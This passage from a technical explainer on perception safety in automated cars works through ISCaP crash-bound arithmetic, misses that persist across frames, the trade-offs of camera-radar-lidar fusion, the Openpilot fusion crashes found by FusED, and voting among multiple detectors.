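| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
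| Contribution to M | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ for each approach to a stopped car. Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so E is 1.11 / 500, or about 0.0022 per frame. With C set to 1, the final bound is

0.0022 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

This probability is small, but it applies to each frame, and the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound allows about one crash every 125 hours, or every 5,000 kilometres. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) write in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that an automated car would need fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour to match the average German driver. The bound is about 800 times that rate. Salay and colleagues do not claim that it is acceptable, and their cautious assumptions raise it,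 but an analyst should always check the unit of such a figure.

The same formula shows how much credit the tracker gets. Without coasting, five misses would be enough, and at a miss rate of 6.7 per cent the probability of at least five misses in 55 frames is 31 per cent. On these assumptions, nine frames of coasting raise the threshold to 14 misses and cut the probability to about one in 87,000, a reduction by a factor of about 27,000.

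### Why three misses dominate the result

Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of the total, even though they are rare and the detector missed a smaller share of the cars in them. This is because the sample is small and the binomial tail is steep. The miss rate of 4.5 per cent comes from just three misses in 67 frames, so its confidence interval is wide. The probability of 14 misses rises from about one in ten million at a miss rate of 4.5 per cent to one in 500 at 11.0 per cent.

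If Salay and colleagues had measured the same 4.5 per cent miss rate on 1,479 crowded frames, its upper bound would have been 5.9 per cent. The final bound would then have been about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a ninth of the published figure, with no change to the detector.

The published figure may also be too low because its confidence interval uses a normal approximation. Salay and colleagues consider this adequate for more than 30 samples, but it is poor with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence level gives an upper bound of 15.4 per cent instead of 11.0. The probability of 14 misses is then 3.6 per cent, and the final bound is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 16 times the published one.

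The two recalculations show where the next test data should come from, which is one of the uses Salay and colleagues intended for the template. They don't measure how well the detector performs in crowds.

### The same case with a camera

A team that retrains or replaces its detector can keep the structure of its ISCaP argument and update only the measured miss rates. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reuses the stopped-car case in this way with a camera detector, YOLOv5, and BDD100K, a collection of driving images that includes night and snow. It keeps the nine frames of coasting, the five further misses and the 500 metres between stopped cars.

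A monitoring program sorted the images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality. The safety case excludes two groups in which the detector was unreliable. Its bound for the other eight is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, which is about 2,300 times Salay and colleagues' figure and would allow 18 crashes an hour.

Part of the difference may be because the published formulas multiply a misperception rate of 23 per cent directly by the exposure of 0.0022, without showing the conversion from one missed frame to 14. A single miss therefore appears to count as a crash, and the tracker gets no credit.

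Adding the step would not correct the result. If the detector missed the car on 23 per cent of frames, a 55-frame approach would contain about 13 misses on average, and the probability of at least 14 would be about 40 per cent. But the tracker drops the car only after nine misses in a row, which would happen in about one approach in 14,000 if misses were independent. Counting any 14 misses is a reasonable shortcut for a good detector, but for a weak one the pattern has to specify consecutive misses.

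The 23 per cent is puzzling because, in a separate test of runtime monitors, hazardous misses occurred in only about half a per cent of images, counting both those the monitors caught and those they let through. The two bounds therefore do not give a fair comparison between lidar and camera.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

The binomial formula treats every frame as an independent trial. Salay and colleagues point out that this is appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Independence also depends on the cause of the error. They suggest that rain may disturb each frame separately, whereas a car's reflective surface causes the same problem on every frame.

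A two-state Markov chain is a simple way to include persistence, because the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the object on the previous frame. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used such chains to make other cars drop out of an automated car's perception for some frames. The detectability property in Motro and Ghosh's tracker also follows a Markov chain.

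Let p be the overall miss rate and a the probability that another miss follows a miss. The probability that the detector misses n given frames in a row is

p × aⁿ⁻¹

If misses are independent, a equals p. In the table, p stays at 6.7 per cent and a varies. The values of a are illustrative, not measured.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Nine given frames in a row | A run of 14 or more in 55 frames |
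|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 5 frames | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 2.9% | 9% |

Every row describes a detector with the same miss rate. If a miss follows a miss 80 per cent of the time, a run of at least 14 misses occurs in about one approach in 30. That is some 3,000 times the probability that Salay and colleagues calculated for normal scenes, even though their figure also counts scattered misses. Counting those makes their estimate more cautious, but not nearly enough to offset the error from assuming that misses are independent.

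Persistence also removes most of the credit that can be claimed for the tracker. Suppose the detector has missed five frames in a row, enough to cause a crash without coasting. With coasting, the run becomes dangerous only if the detector misses the next nine frames too. If misses are independent, the probability of that is 0.067⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If each miss has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent, so coasting makes dangerous runs only about seven times rarer.

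In the extreme case, the detector never finds a particular car. If, again for illustration, this is true of one stopped car in 1,000, the probability of a match rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011 per approach, and the final bound rises about elevenfold, to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. A longer coasting limit would not help with such cars.

Salay and colleagues' test would probably not reveal such cars. On average, only one or two of the 1,479 frames would show one. These cars would add 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, well within the confidence interval's 1.5-point margin for normal scenes.

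Some errors get worse the longer an object stays in view. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) describes an airborne system that compares its observations with a learned model of what is normal for the scene. A black pickup stood across the end of a driveway for the whole flight. The system tracked it, but the model learned from the pickup's presence that a vehicle there was ordinary. The pickup scored 0.129, below the test's threshold of 0.55, so the system ignored it. A calculation that treats each frame as another chance to notice the pickup would wrongly show the risk of a miss falling with time.

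Bad weather and poor visibility can also keep a system from recognising an object in time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a night-time test in rain in which confidence was negligible at the stopping distance of 25.55 metres. It reached about 0.68 by 16.55 metres, too late for a normal stop. In heavy rain with the object partly hidden, confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.05, below the required 0.75.

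The same caution applies to newer methods that start from a detection probability per measurement. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) uses such a probability to calculate how safely a robot can move through an area, and the calculated safety margin grows as the robot collects more observations. If several observations fail for the same reason, they justify a smaller margin than the same number of independent observations would.

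### Measuring persistence in labelled video

The usual measure of missed detections is recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds across all test frames. Recall is not enough to determine a, because shuffling the frames of a video would break up the runs of misses but leave recall unchanged.

Suppose 20 cars are each visible for 20 frames. One detector misses each car once. Another detects 19 of the cars in every frame and never detects the twentieth. Both have a recall of 95 per cent, but a tracker can bridge nearly all of the first detector's misses and none of the second's.

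To measure persistence, an analyst needs video in which the labels give each object the same identity from frame to frame. The analyst first selects the frames that fit the situation, such as those with a car ahead within 35 metres, and then marks each one as a hit (H) or a miss (M). One car might produce this sequence:

H H M M M H H H M H H H

Two of the four misses are followed by another miss, so the estimate of a is 50 per cent. Two of the seven hits that have a next frame, or 29 per cent, are followed by a miss. In the two-state model, the difference between these percentages, 0.21, is the correlation between errors on neighbouring frames. It would be close to zero if misses were independent. Twelve frames are far too few for a real estimate, which would pool transitions from many objects.

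In a two-state chain fitted to pooled data, each extra frame makes a run less likely by the same factor. If the detector finds most cars easily but never finds a few, there will be more very long runs than the chain predicts. The analyst should therefore compare the predicted run lengths with the actual ones, and separately count the objects the detector never found. Salay and colleagues propose using different formulas for typical and unusual cars.

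Separating misses before the first detection from later ones also helps, because a tracker can bridge only the later ones. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) shows both kinds in a single pedestrian's track. The detector first found the pedestrian 2.5 seconds before a possible collision, then lost them again at around 2.25 seconds.

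Labels can make runs of misses look shorter than they are. Lyssenko and colleagues note that Argoverse-HD, one of the label sets they used, gives a pedestrian a new identity after they have been completely hidden. A long run can then appear as two short ones at the ends of separate tracks. The researchers joined these pieces by matching them to a second set of labels. Similarly, if a recording ends during a run, the analyst knows only the run's minimum length.

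The sample size is the number of different objects, not the number of frames. A hundred frames of one oddly shaped trailer are closer to one observation than to a hundred. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one stopped car in 1,000, an analyst would need data on about 3,000 different stopped cars with no misses.

Published run lengths for cars are hard to find. *Following the Flow* (2026) records the longest run of misses for each target, but its targets are small objects filmed with event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole images. It also divides each run by the time the target was present, while a hazard analysis needs the run's length in seconds. A result of 0.2 could mean 0.2 seconds for a target present for one second, or two seconds for a target present for ten.

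Averages can also mislead. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a system that warns of roadworks. The median error in when its warnings started was 1.3 seconds, but the mean was 2.7 seconds because a few errors were much larger. Some of the warnings came too early, so these errors don't measure runs of missed detections. But if run lengths are similarly uneven, the few longest runs will cause most of the risk.

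### The same failure rate in different driving

Popov and colleagues give figures for how long a perception system fails to detect a hazard, which they derived from an earlier analysis that used a public Lyft dataset. The average was 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections, 2.9 seconds in slow driving at intersections, and 1.6 seconds for the other two combinations of speed and location.

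At ten frames a second, 0.8 seconds is eight frames. In the two-state model, an average run of eight misses corresponds to an 88 per cent chance that a miss follows a miss. The 80 per cent used above is therefore plausible, although these figures describe hazards that a whole perception system missed, and a single detector's gaps may be shorter.

They mainly wanted to estimate how likely a car is to have an accident when failures in its perception or driving decisions coincide with hazards on the road. They modelled a car that moves at random between eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 m/s (54 km/h) and whether it needs to brake for a hazard. They took the rates at which the car changes state from recordings of human drivers. Whenever the car enters a braking state, it may overlook the hazard for a while, and detecting it late may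 lead to an accident.

To see where perception failures do the most harm, Popov and colleagues applied the same probability of overlooking a hazard to one braking state at a time. Failures between intersections did more harm than failures at intersections in fast driving, but less harm in slow driving. They conclude that a developer should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections.

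Exposure probably explains part of this. In the recordings, drivers went from fast driving to braking 2,870 times between intersections, but only twice within an intersection. Exposure is the factor E in ISCaP. A detector with the same miss rate everywhere causes more crashes where dangerous situations are more common.

If the perception system has a one-in-1,000 chance of overlooking a hazard in every braking state, the model gives a 0.1 per cent probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving. If the chance is one in 10,000, that probability is about ten times lower. Popov and colleagues consider both failure rates very optimistic for current perception systems.

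They also found that the length of the delay in detecting a hazard had a negligible effect on safety. But their model assigns the same chance of an accident to every late detection, however long the delay, so its results cannot show a threshold like 0.48 seconds. In the stopped-car case, a few tenths of a second decide whether the car crashes. The model is useful for comparing driving situations, but an analyst still has to use the vehicle's speed and brakes to work out how many misses each situation allows.

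## What sensor fusion corrects and what it passes on

The stopped-car calculation assumes that the approaching car has a single lidar detector. If it also has a radar, 14 missed detections cause a crash only if the radar also misses the stopped car or the software discards what the radar found. The design of the sensor fusion stage therefore determines which sensor errors reach the planner.

### What each sensor measures well and badly

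The usual sensors are cameras, lidar and radar. They work on different physical principles, so they tend to fail in different conditions.

| Sensor | Measures well | Measures badly | Common causes of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and fine detail, such as lane markings and traffic lights | Distance, which software has to estimate from a flat image | Darkness, low sun, fog, dirt or raindrops on the lens |
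| Lidar | Distance and shape, by day or night | Colour, and dark surfaces that absorb the laser | Fog, rain and snow, which shorten its range and can create false points |
| Radar | Distance and relative speed, even in the dark and in most bad weather | Small objects and fine detail | Irrelevant metal objects, and echoes that bounce off walls or barriers |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists most of these weaknesses. Cameras are also cheap, which is partly why *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) builds its design for a mass-market car around them.

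A radar supplies the distance that a camera image lacks, and the camera can identify an object that the radar registers only as a strong echo.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

*Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Hu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three types of fusion by the stage at which they combine the data.

Early fusion combines raw data. For example, the software might project each lidar point onto the camera image, so that some pixels carry a measured distance as well as a colour. One detector then produces a single list of objects from the combined data.

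In intermediate fusion, each sensor has its own part of the software, which reduces the sensor's data to features, such as colour patterns in an image or the locations of radar echoes. The software then merges the features, and a shared final part turns them into one list of objects.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and often its own tracker, so each sensor has its own list of objects. The software matches objects across the lists and decides which unmatched ones to keep. It then combines the positions and speeds of the matched ones.

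A channel is a complete path from sensor data to an answer and can do the task without the other paths. Of the three designs, only late fusion has separate channels by default. If the camera detector misses a cyclist but the radar detector finds her, the software can keep the radar detection. In early or intermediate fusion, the radar data may help the shared detector find the cyclist, but there is no radar-only answer to correct that detector's mistakes.

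Late fusion can miss objects because each detector discards weak evidence before the lists are combined. Suppose the camera detector and the radar detector each give a distant pedestrian a confidence of 0.4, and each drops anything below 0.5. Both lists are then empty, and no fusion rule can recover the pedestrian. An early or intermediate design could combine the two weak signals before applying a threshold. Such a design may well detect more objects, but it has no separate channels for which an analyst could claim credit.

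### Accepting either report or requiring both

The central choice in late fusion is what to do when one sensor reports an object and the other doesn't. Suppose sensor A misses 5 per cent of real obstacles and sensor B misses 10 per cent. When the road is clear, A reports a false obstacle on 1 per cent of frames and B on 2 per cent. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the software accepts a report from either sensor, it misses an obstacle only when both sensors do, but it passes on the false detections of both:

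misses = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

false detections = 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%

If it requires both sensors to report the obstacle, the effect is the opposite:

misses = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

false detections = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%

Obstacles are rare, so the percentages alone give a poor idea of what the car would do. The last two columns of the table assume an obstacle in one in every 1,000 frames.

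| Rule | Miss rate | False-detection rate | Misses per million frames | False detections per million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A alone | 5% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Sensor B alone | 10% | 2% | 100 | 19,980 |
| Accept either | 0.5% | 2.98% | 5 | 29,770 |
| Require both | 14.5% | 0.02% | 145 | 200 |

Compared with using sensor A alone, accepting a detection from either sensor prevents 45 misses but adds almost 20,000 false detections, or about 440 for each miss prevented. Requiring a detection from both sensors removes 98 per cent of A's false detections but nearly triples its misses. With two sensors, a yes-or-no rule therefore masks one type of error but increases the other.

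In a braking system, a miss can keep the car from braking, and a false detection can make it brake needlessly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the serious cases safety-critical misses and safety-critical ghosts. They treat needless braking as a safety problem in its own right because it can be dangerous, most of all when the car is travelling fast and another car is close behind. An analyst who claims credit for fewer misses should therefore also state how many more ghosts the rule lets through.

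A tracker after the fusion stage can ease the trade-off. Suppose the software accepts a report from either sensor but confirms an object only after three detections in a row. If errors are also independent from frame to frame, it confirms 98.5 per cent of real obstacles within their first three frames, and a ghost at a given spot passes about 26 times in a million. Both figures are better than those for requiring both sensors to agree in a single frame, which finds 85.5 per cent of obstacles and passes 200 ghosts in a million. The tracker adds the usual confirmation delay, and the benefit shrinks quickly if the same ghost persists.

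### How fusion combines two measurements

When the camera and radar both detect the same car, the software has to combine their measurements. A common method weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of that sensor's error. If σ is 3 metres for the camera's distance estimate and 0.5 metres for the radar's, the weights are 0.11 and 4, so the radar's estimate gets about 97 per cent of the total weight.

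A 5-metre error in the camera's estimate moves the fused distance by only 14 centimetres, but a 2-metre error in the radar's estimate moves it by 1.95 metres. The method therefore masks errors in the less precise sensor very well but passes on nearly all of an error in the more precise one. The weights help only while they match the sensors' actual errors, but designers usually set them from tests of working sensors.

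### When fusion relies on the wrong sensor

Zhong and colleagues studied this problem in Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering while a human driver stays attentive. The version they tested, 0.8.5, used late fusion of camera and radar to find the vehicle ahead. It followed three rules in order:

1. If the car is moving very slowly and the radar detects something close, use the closest radar object.
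2. Otherwise, if no camera detection has a confidence above 50 per cent, report that there is no vehicle ahead.
3. If there is a confident camera detection, use the best-matching radar measurement, or the camera's own measurement if none matches.

Except at very low speed, the radar could refine the position of a vehicle the camera had found but could not add one the camera had missed.

In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in from the right and was 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar measured 3.9 metres. The camera estimated 11.8 metres with only 13.5 per cent confidence, so the second rule reported an empty lane and the car accelerated into the cyclist. In another crash, a car had collided with the one next to it and was blocking the road. The camera's confidence was 49.9 per cent, just below the 50 per cent the rule required.

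Agreement between the sensors can also be misleading, because they may be measuring different objects. In a third crash, the camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead. The wrong distance happened to match the radar's measurement of a vehicle in the next lane, so the software used that vehicle's data and braked too gently.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a MathWorks fusion method that uses a Kalman filter and gives radar more influence. When a police car began to cut in front of the test car, the radar measured its position accurately. But the method selected only vehicles already in the test car's lane, so it discarded this measurement until it was too late to stop.

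Zhong and colleagues built FusED, a tool that searches for such crashes automatically. It starts with random traffic scenes in a simulator, each with six other vehicles whose type, speed and lane changes it can vary. It scores each scene on whether the car crashed, how close it came to the vehicle ahead, and how often fusion went wrong in the last 2.5 seconds. FusED then recombines and alters the best-scoring scenes to make new ones, for ten generations of 50 simulations each.

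Fusion counts as wrong on a frame if its output is off by more than 4 metres in distance, 1 metre sideways or 2.5 m/s in speed, while at least one sensor is within all three limits. Including these errors in the score made the search more efficient. FusED found 23 to 65 per cent more crashes caused by fusion than the better of two simpler searches did.

A crash that follows a fusion mistake may still have another cause, such as a vehicle cutting in too late for any system to stop. Zhong and colleagues therefore replayed each crash, changing only the fusion method. The replacement was an idealised method that always chose the sensor closest to the truth. If the crash no longer happened, they attributed it to the original fusion method.

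This test works only if nothing else changes between the two runs. Communication delays between the simulator and Openpilot could alter the outcome, so Zhong and colleagues made the communication synchronous. They then repeated 100 scenes with crashes and 100 without, and every scene ended the same way as before.

FusED found more than 150 crashes caused by fusion. The replays are good evidence that the correct information was available in each crash. They don't show that a real system could have identified it, because the idealised method used the true position of every vehicle.

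The repair that Zhong and colleagues tried is better evidence on that point. They extended the MathWorks method to include vehicles drifting towards the car's lane. When they replayed 182 distinct crashes with the extended method, 137 no longer happened, including 110 of the 130 that Openpilot's own rules had caused. But including more vehicles may also make the car brake needlessly more often, which they could not have detected because they tested the repair only on crashes they had already found.

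FusED is now mainly of historical interest. It tested only late fusion, in software from 2021 and on two simulated roads. Because its search was designed to find crashes, the figure of 150 doesn't measure how often crashes happen in ordinary driving. Later tools also test damaged sensors. FADE (2025), for example, injects faults into camera and lidar data. The mechanism that FusED exposed still matters wherever a fixed rule gives one sensor a veto.

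### Faults that leave each sensor looking healthy

In the Openpilot crashes, one sensor gave wrong or doubtful data while the other was about right. Fusion can also fail when every sensor seems to work. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. They argue that fusion often assumes that the sensors degrade independently and that their measurements are consistent with each other. This assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps working, but calibration, software and combined faults can violate it.

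Calibration gives the software each sensor's position on the car and the direction it points. It can become wrong gradually through vibration and ageing, or suddenly after a knock or a repair. If a camera turns by one degree, the measured position of an object shifts sideways by 0.87 metres at a distance of 50 metres and by 1.75 metres at 100 metres.

Suppose the fusion software matches a camera detection to a radar detection only if they are within a metre of each other. At 100 metres, the misaligned camera and the radar both detect the car ahead, but their detections are more than a metre apart and don't match. The software then drops the car if it requires both sensors to confirm an object, or passes two cars to the planner, one of them in the wrong place, if it accepts either sensor. Some systems give less weight to a sensor whose data look poor, but this doesn't help here, because the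 misaligned camera still produces sharp images.

A frozen frame is a software fault in which the sensor keeps outputting the same image. If the last good image showed an empty road, the detector keeps finding an empty road with the same confidence. If the frozen image contains a ghost, the detector will normally report it on every repetition, so the ghost also passes the tracker's confirmation rule.

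Delayed sensor data cause position errors. Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit that inserts faults into recorded driving data, including delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for camera and lidar frames and 0.25 to 2 seconds for radar frames. A car driving at 40 km/h towards a stopped car covers 8.9 metres in 0.8 seconds and 22.2 metres in 2 seconds, so data that old make the stopped car seem that much farther away.

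In the earlier example, the car should begin to brake 34.7 metres from the stopped car. If fusion takes the distance from a radar whose data is 2 seconds late, the car begins to brake at 12.5 metres, which is too late to stop because even emergency braking needs 21.6 metres. The radar measures every distance correctly, but the software treats each measurement as current.

Combined faults are harder to recognise. In an example from Possenti and colleagues, heat slightly warps a radar's housing and changes the direction of its beam. Near reflective surfaces, this could create ghost detections that come and go with the temperature and look like ordinary clutter. The researchers derived these combinations by reasoning from single faults, so a hazard analysis can use them as plausible scenarios but not as a record of faults that have occurred on the road.

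Each fault needs its own check. Comparing where different sensors place the same objects can reveal a calibration error, while timestamps and frame sequences can reveal frozen or late data. A timestamp helps only if it records when the sensor captured the frame, because a late frame looks current if the software adds the timestamp on arrival.

Without such checks, masking can hide a broken sensor. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. In the earlier example, a system that accepts either report misses 0.5 per cent of obstacles. If sensor A stops detecting anything without reporting a fault, the miss rate rises 20-fold to sensor B's 10 per cent, yet the car will still drive normally most of the time. An analyst who claims the 0.5 per cent therefore also needs evidence that the system would detect the loss of sensor A, and how soon.

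### Testing learned fusion with a bad sensor

In most early and intermediate fusion, a neural network combines the data and learns from examples how much to rely on each sensor. Designers can train it to cope with bad input, but it will mostly learn to cope with the kinds in its training data. According to Possenti and colleagues, public collections of difficult driving data concentrate on weather and contain few examples of hardware, calibration or software faults. Good results in fog are therefore weak evidence that the network can cope with a camera that has turned by one degree.

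A basic test is to remove each sensor's data in turn and measure how many objects the network still finds. If removing the camera barely changes the result but removing the lidar halves it, the camera cannot make up for the loss of the lidar, even if the system diagram shows the two as redundant. The test should also include delayed and misaligned frames. These look normal, so they may be harder to handle than missing data, which is easy to recognise.

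The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues covers both kinds, with 94 fault routines across the three sensors and up to four severity levels. They demonstrate it on single frames, but do not measure how far any fusion system's performance falls or calibrate the severity levels against real damaged sensors. They advise that its results can show which faults a system is sensitive to, but should not be used as failure rates in a safety case.

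### Do more types of sensor make a car safer?

Companies disagree about whether a car needs several types of sensor. Tesla relies on cameras, and in 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X that lidar and radar reduce safety because the software has to choose between conflicting readings when theirs don't match the cameras'.

Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driving systems, took the opposite position in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, writing for the company, propose three subsystems that use different technologies, each of which judges whether the current situation is dangerous. The car follows the majority. To miss a danger, at least two of the three must miss it. If each does so with probability p, independently, the probability that the majority does is at most 3p². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the total is at most

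3p² + 3p² = 6p²

A majority vote among three subsystems reduces both misses and ghosts, so it avoids the trade-off that arises with two sensors. If each subsystem independently misses 5 per cent of obstacles and reports a ghost on 1 per cent of clear frames, the majority misses 0.73 per cent and reports a ghost on 0.03 per cent.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye were mainly interested in how much driving data testing requires. Their target is fewer than one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours, which would take about a billion hours of data to verify directly. With the majority rule, 6p² reaches that target when each subsystem makes one such error in about 77,000 hours. Testing each subsystem separately would then take on the order of 100,000 hours of data.

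The saving depends on the errors being nearly independent, because the bound rises in proportion to any excess of joint failures over what independence would predict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar and cameras fail for different reasons. They acknowledge that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, so that the two rarely make the same type of mistake.

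That last step is doubtful. Possenti and colleagues list reduced range among the effects of fog on lidar, so the lidar can miss a distant car in the same fog that hides it from the camera. Mobileye says that in heavy fog the affected subsystems would classify high speed as dangerous, so the car would slow down. This helps if the subsystems correctly estimate how little they can detect, but it does not make their errors independent.

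The Openpilot crashes are relevant to Tesla's argument because they confirm that conflicts between sensors can end badly. But in each of the crashes described above, the camera's data were wrong or too uncertain, while the radar's measurement was accurate or nearly so. Removing the radar would have left the car with the worse information. These crashes are a biased sample, though, because Openpilot's rules favoured the camera, so a search for its fusion mistakes would naturally find cases where the camera was wrong.

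Favouring the radar would cause other problems. Zhong and colleagues point out that a car that always followed the closest radar object might never overtake a slow vehicle in the next lane, because it would treat that vehicle as the one ahead. A designer who cannot find a good rule for such conflicts has a reason to leave the radar out, but the car then has no second measurement when the camera misses something.

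Neither company supported its argument with measured error rates for the two designs. For a particular car, an analyst can check whether it brakes when the radar finds an object that the camera misses. The Openpilot version that Zhong and colleagues tested did so only at very low speed, so its radar deserved almost no credit for masking the camera's missed detections.

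## Running several models and choosing between their outputs

A designer can give the same camera image to several detectors and compare their outputs instead of adding a radar. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Running two identical copies of a trained model doesn't protect against its errors, because both copies make the same mistake on the same image.

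*N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) proposes making the answers differ by using different models or by giving one model different inputs, such as images from two cameras. In its numerical example, each model is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs. Two models that share half their errors are both wrong on 10 per cent of inputs. If one model is given two inputs, and an error on the first makes an error on the second 40 per cent likely, it is wrong on both 8 per cent of the time. When the two methods are combined, both answers are wrong about 6 per cent of the time.

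In these figures, the system fails only when both answers are wrong. But the two models that share half their errors also disagree on a fifth of all inputs, with one right and the other wrong, and the system has to handle those inputs too.

### What happens when the answers differ

| Arrangement | On disagreement | Safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that must agree | The system gives no output | Only if the machine can safely wait or stop |
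| Three models with a majority vote | The two that agree win; if all three differ, there is no output | Needed only when all three differ |
| One model with several inputs | The system votes on the answers, as with several models | As for voting, but every answer has the same model's blind spots |
| A main model, a checker and a backup | If the checker rejects the main answer, the backup's answer replaces it | Yes, but nothing checks the backup |
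| A complex channel with a simpler monitor | The monitor raises an alarm | Only if the designers add one, because the monitor has no complete answer of its own |

When its models disagree, a program that sorts photographs can skip the image, but a car keeps moving. At 40 km/h and 10 frames per second, it travels 1.1 metres for every frame without an output, so an analyst has to know what the car does until the next output.

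### Matching boxes before counting votes

Voting on labels is simple. If three models read a traffic sign as "30", "30" and "50", the answer is "30". Object detectors, however, produce lists of boxes that may differ in length and order, so the software has to work out which boxes refer to the same object before it can vote.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a common method to combine detector outputs. It pools the boxes from all detectors and groups those that have the same class and whose overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. It then keeps either all groups, only those with boxes from at least half of the detectors, or only those with boxes from every detector.

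A matching error can look like disagreement. If two boxes of equal size and width w are shifted sideways by a distance s, their overlap is

(w − s) / (w + s)

With a threshold of 0.5, the boxes match only if the shift is no more than a third of their width. With a threshold of 0.8, the limit is a ninth, or about 4 pixels for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide. Two detectors can therefore both find the pedestrian but have their boxes put in separate groups with one vote each, so a majority rule discards both. The same happens if one detector labels her a pedestrian and the other a cyclist.

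A matching error can also make detectors appear to agree. Suppose two people stand close together, so that their boxes are offset by a quarter of their width and have an intersection over union of 0.6. One detector finds only the person on the left and another finds only the person on the right. The software counts the two detections as votes for one person and doesn't report the other person to the planner.

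### How a vote removes a correct detection

Suppose three detectors process an image of a pedestrian in dark clothes. Detector A finds her, but B and C both miss her. The software forms a group containing only A's box. The majority rule requires two boxes, so the software deletes the group and the planner receives no detection of the pedestrian. Here the car would have been safer with A alone.

How often this happens depends on how many misses the detectors share. The earlier figure of 0.7 per cent, for a majority of three that each miss 5 per cent, holds only if the misses are independent. If B and C always miss the same 5 per cent, the majority misses at least 5 per cent, however good A is. If A misses 1 per cent, adding B and C makes the system miss at least five times as often as A would alone.

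Accepting a report from any detector would save the pedestrian, but it would also mean accepting every false detection. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, a car that brakes when any of three sensors triggers braking does so needlessly three times as often as a car with one sensor.

### More cameras or more models

Nagao and Machida tested both of Machida's methods in CARLA, a driving simulator. To vary the input, they mounted five cameras side by side, 30 centimetres apart, and ran the same detector on 2,000 images from each. To vary the model, they ran five detectors on the centre camera's images. They scored the results with mAP, a standard detection measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. They also calculated coverage, the share of objects and ghosts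 that at least one detector handles correctly.

| | Coverage | mAP, keep every group | mAP, at least half | mAP, all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 80.6% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| One detector, five cameras | 90.3% | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
| Three detectors, one camera | 93.2% | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| Four detectors, one camera | 95.0% | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
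| Five detectors, one camera | 95.6% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

As cameras were added, at least one of them was right more often, but the final output got worse under every voting rule. Much of the decline probably happened because the software failed to match boxes from different cameras that showed the same object. If the cameras faced the same way and the software did not correct for their positions, a 30-centimetre offset between two cameras would shift a person 60 centimetres wide by half their width in the image. The two boxes would then have an intersection over union of 0.33, too low to match. Nagao and Machida also note that some objects are hidden from the side cameras.

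Different models did slightly better. The best of the five detectors scored 0.588 alone. Three detectors with a majority vote scored lower than that, and four scored only slightly higher. Four may have done best partly because they needed only two votes to agree, while five needed three.

Nagao and Machida treat coverage as the highest reliability that any voting rule could reach. Coverage is a sound upper limit because no vote can correct an error that every detector makes, but a rule that only counts votes cannot reach it. A box from a single detector may be a real pedestrian that the others missed, or it may be a ghost. Reaching the limit would mean keeping the pedestrian and deleting the ghost, but each has one vote, so the rule has to treat them the same way.

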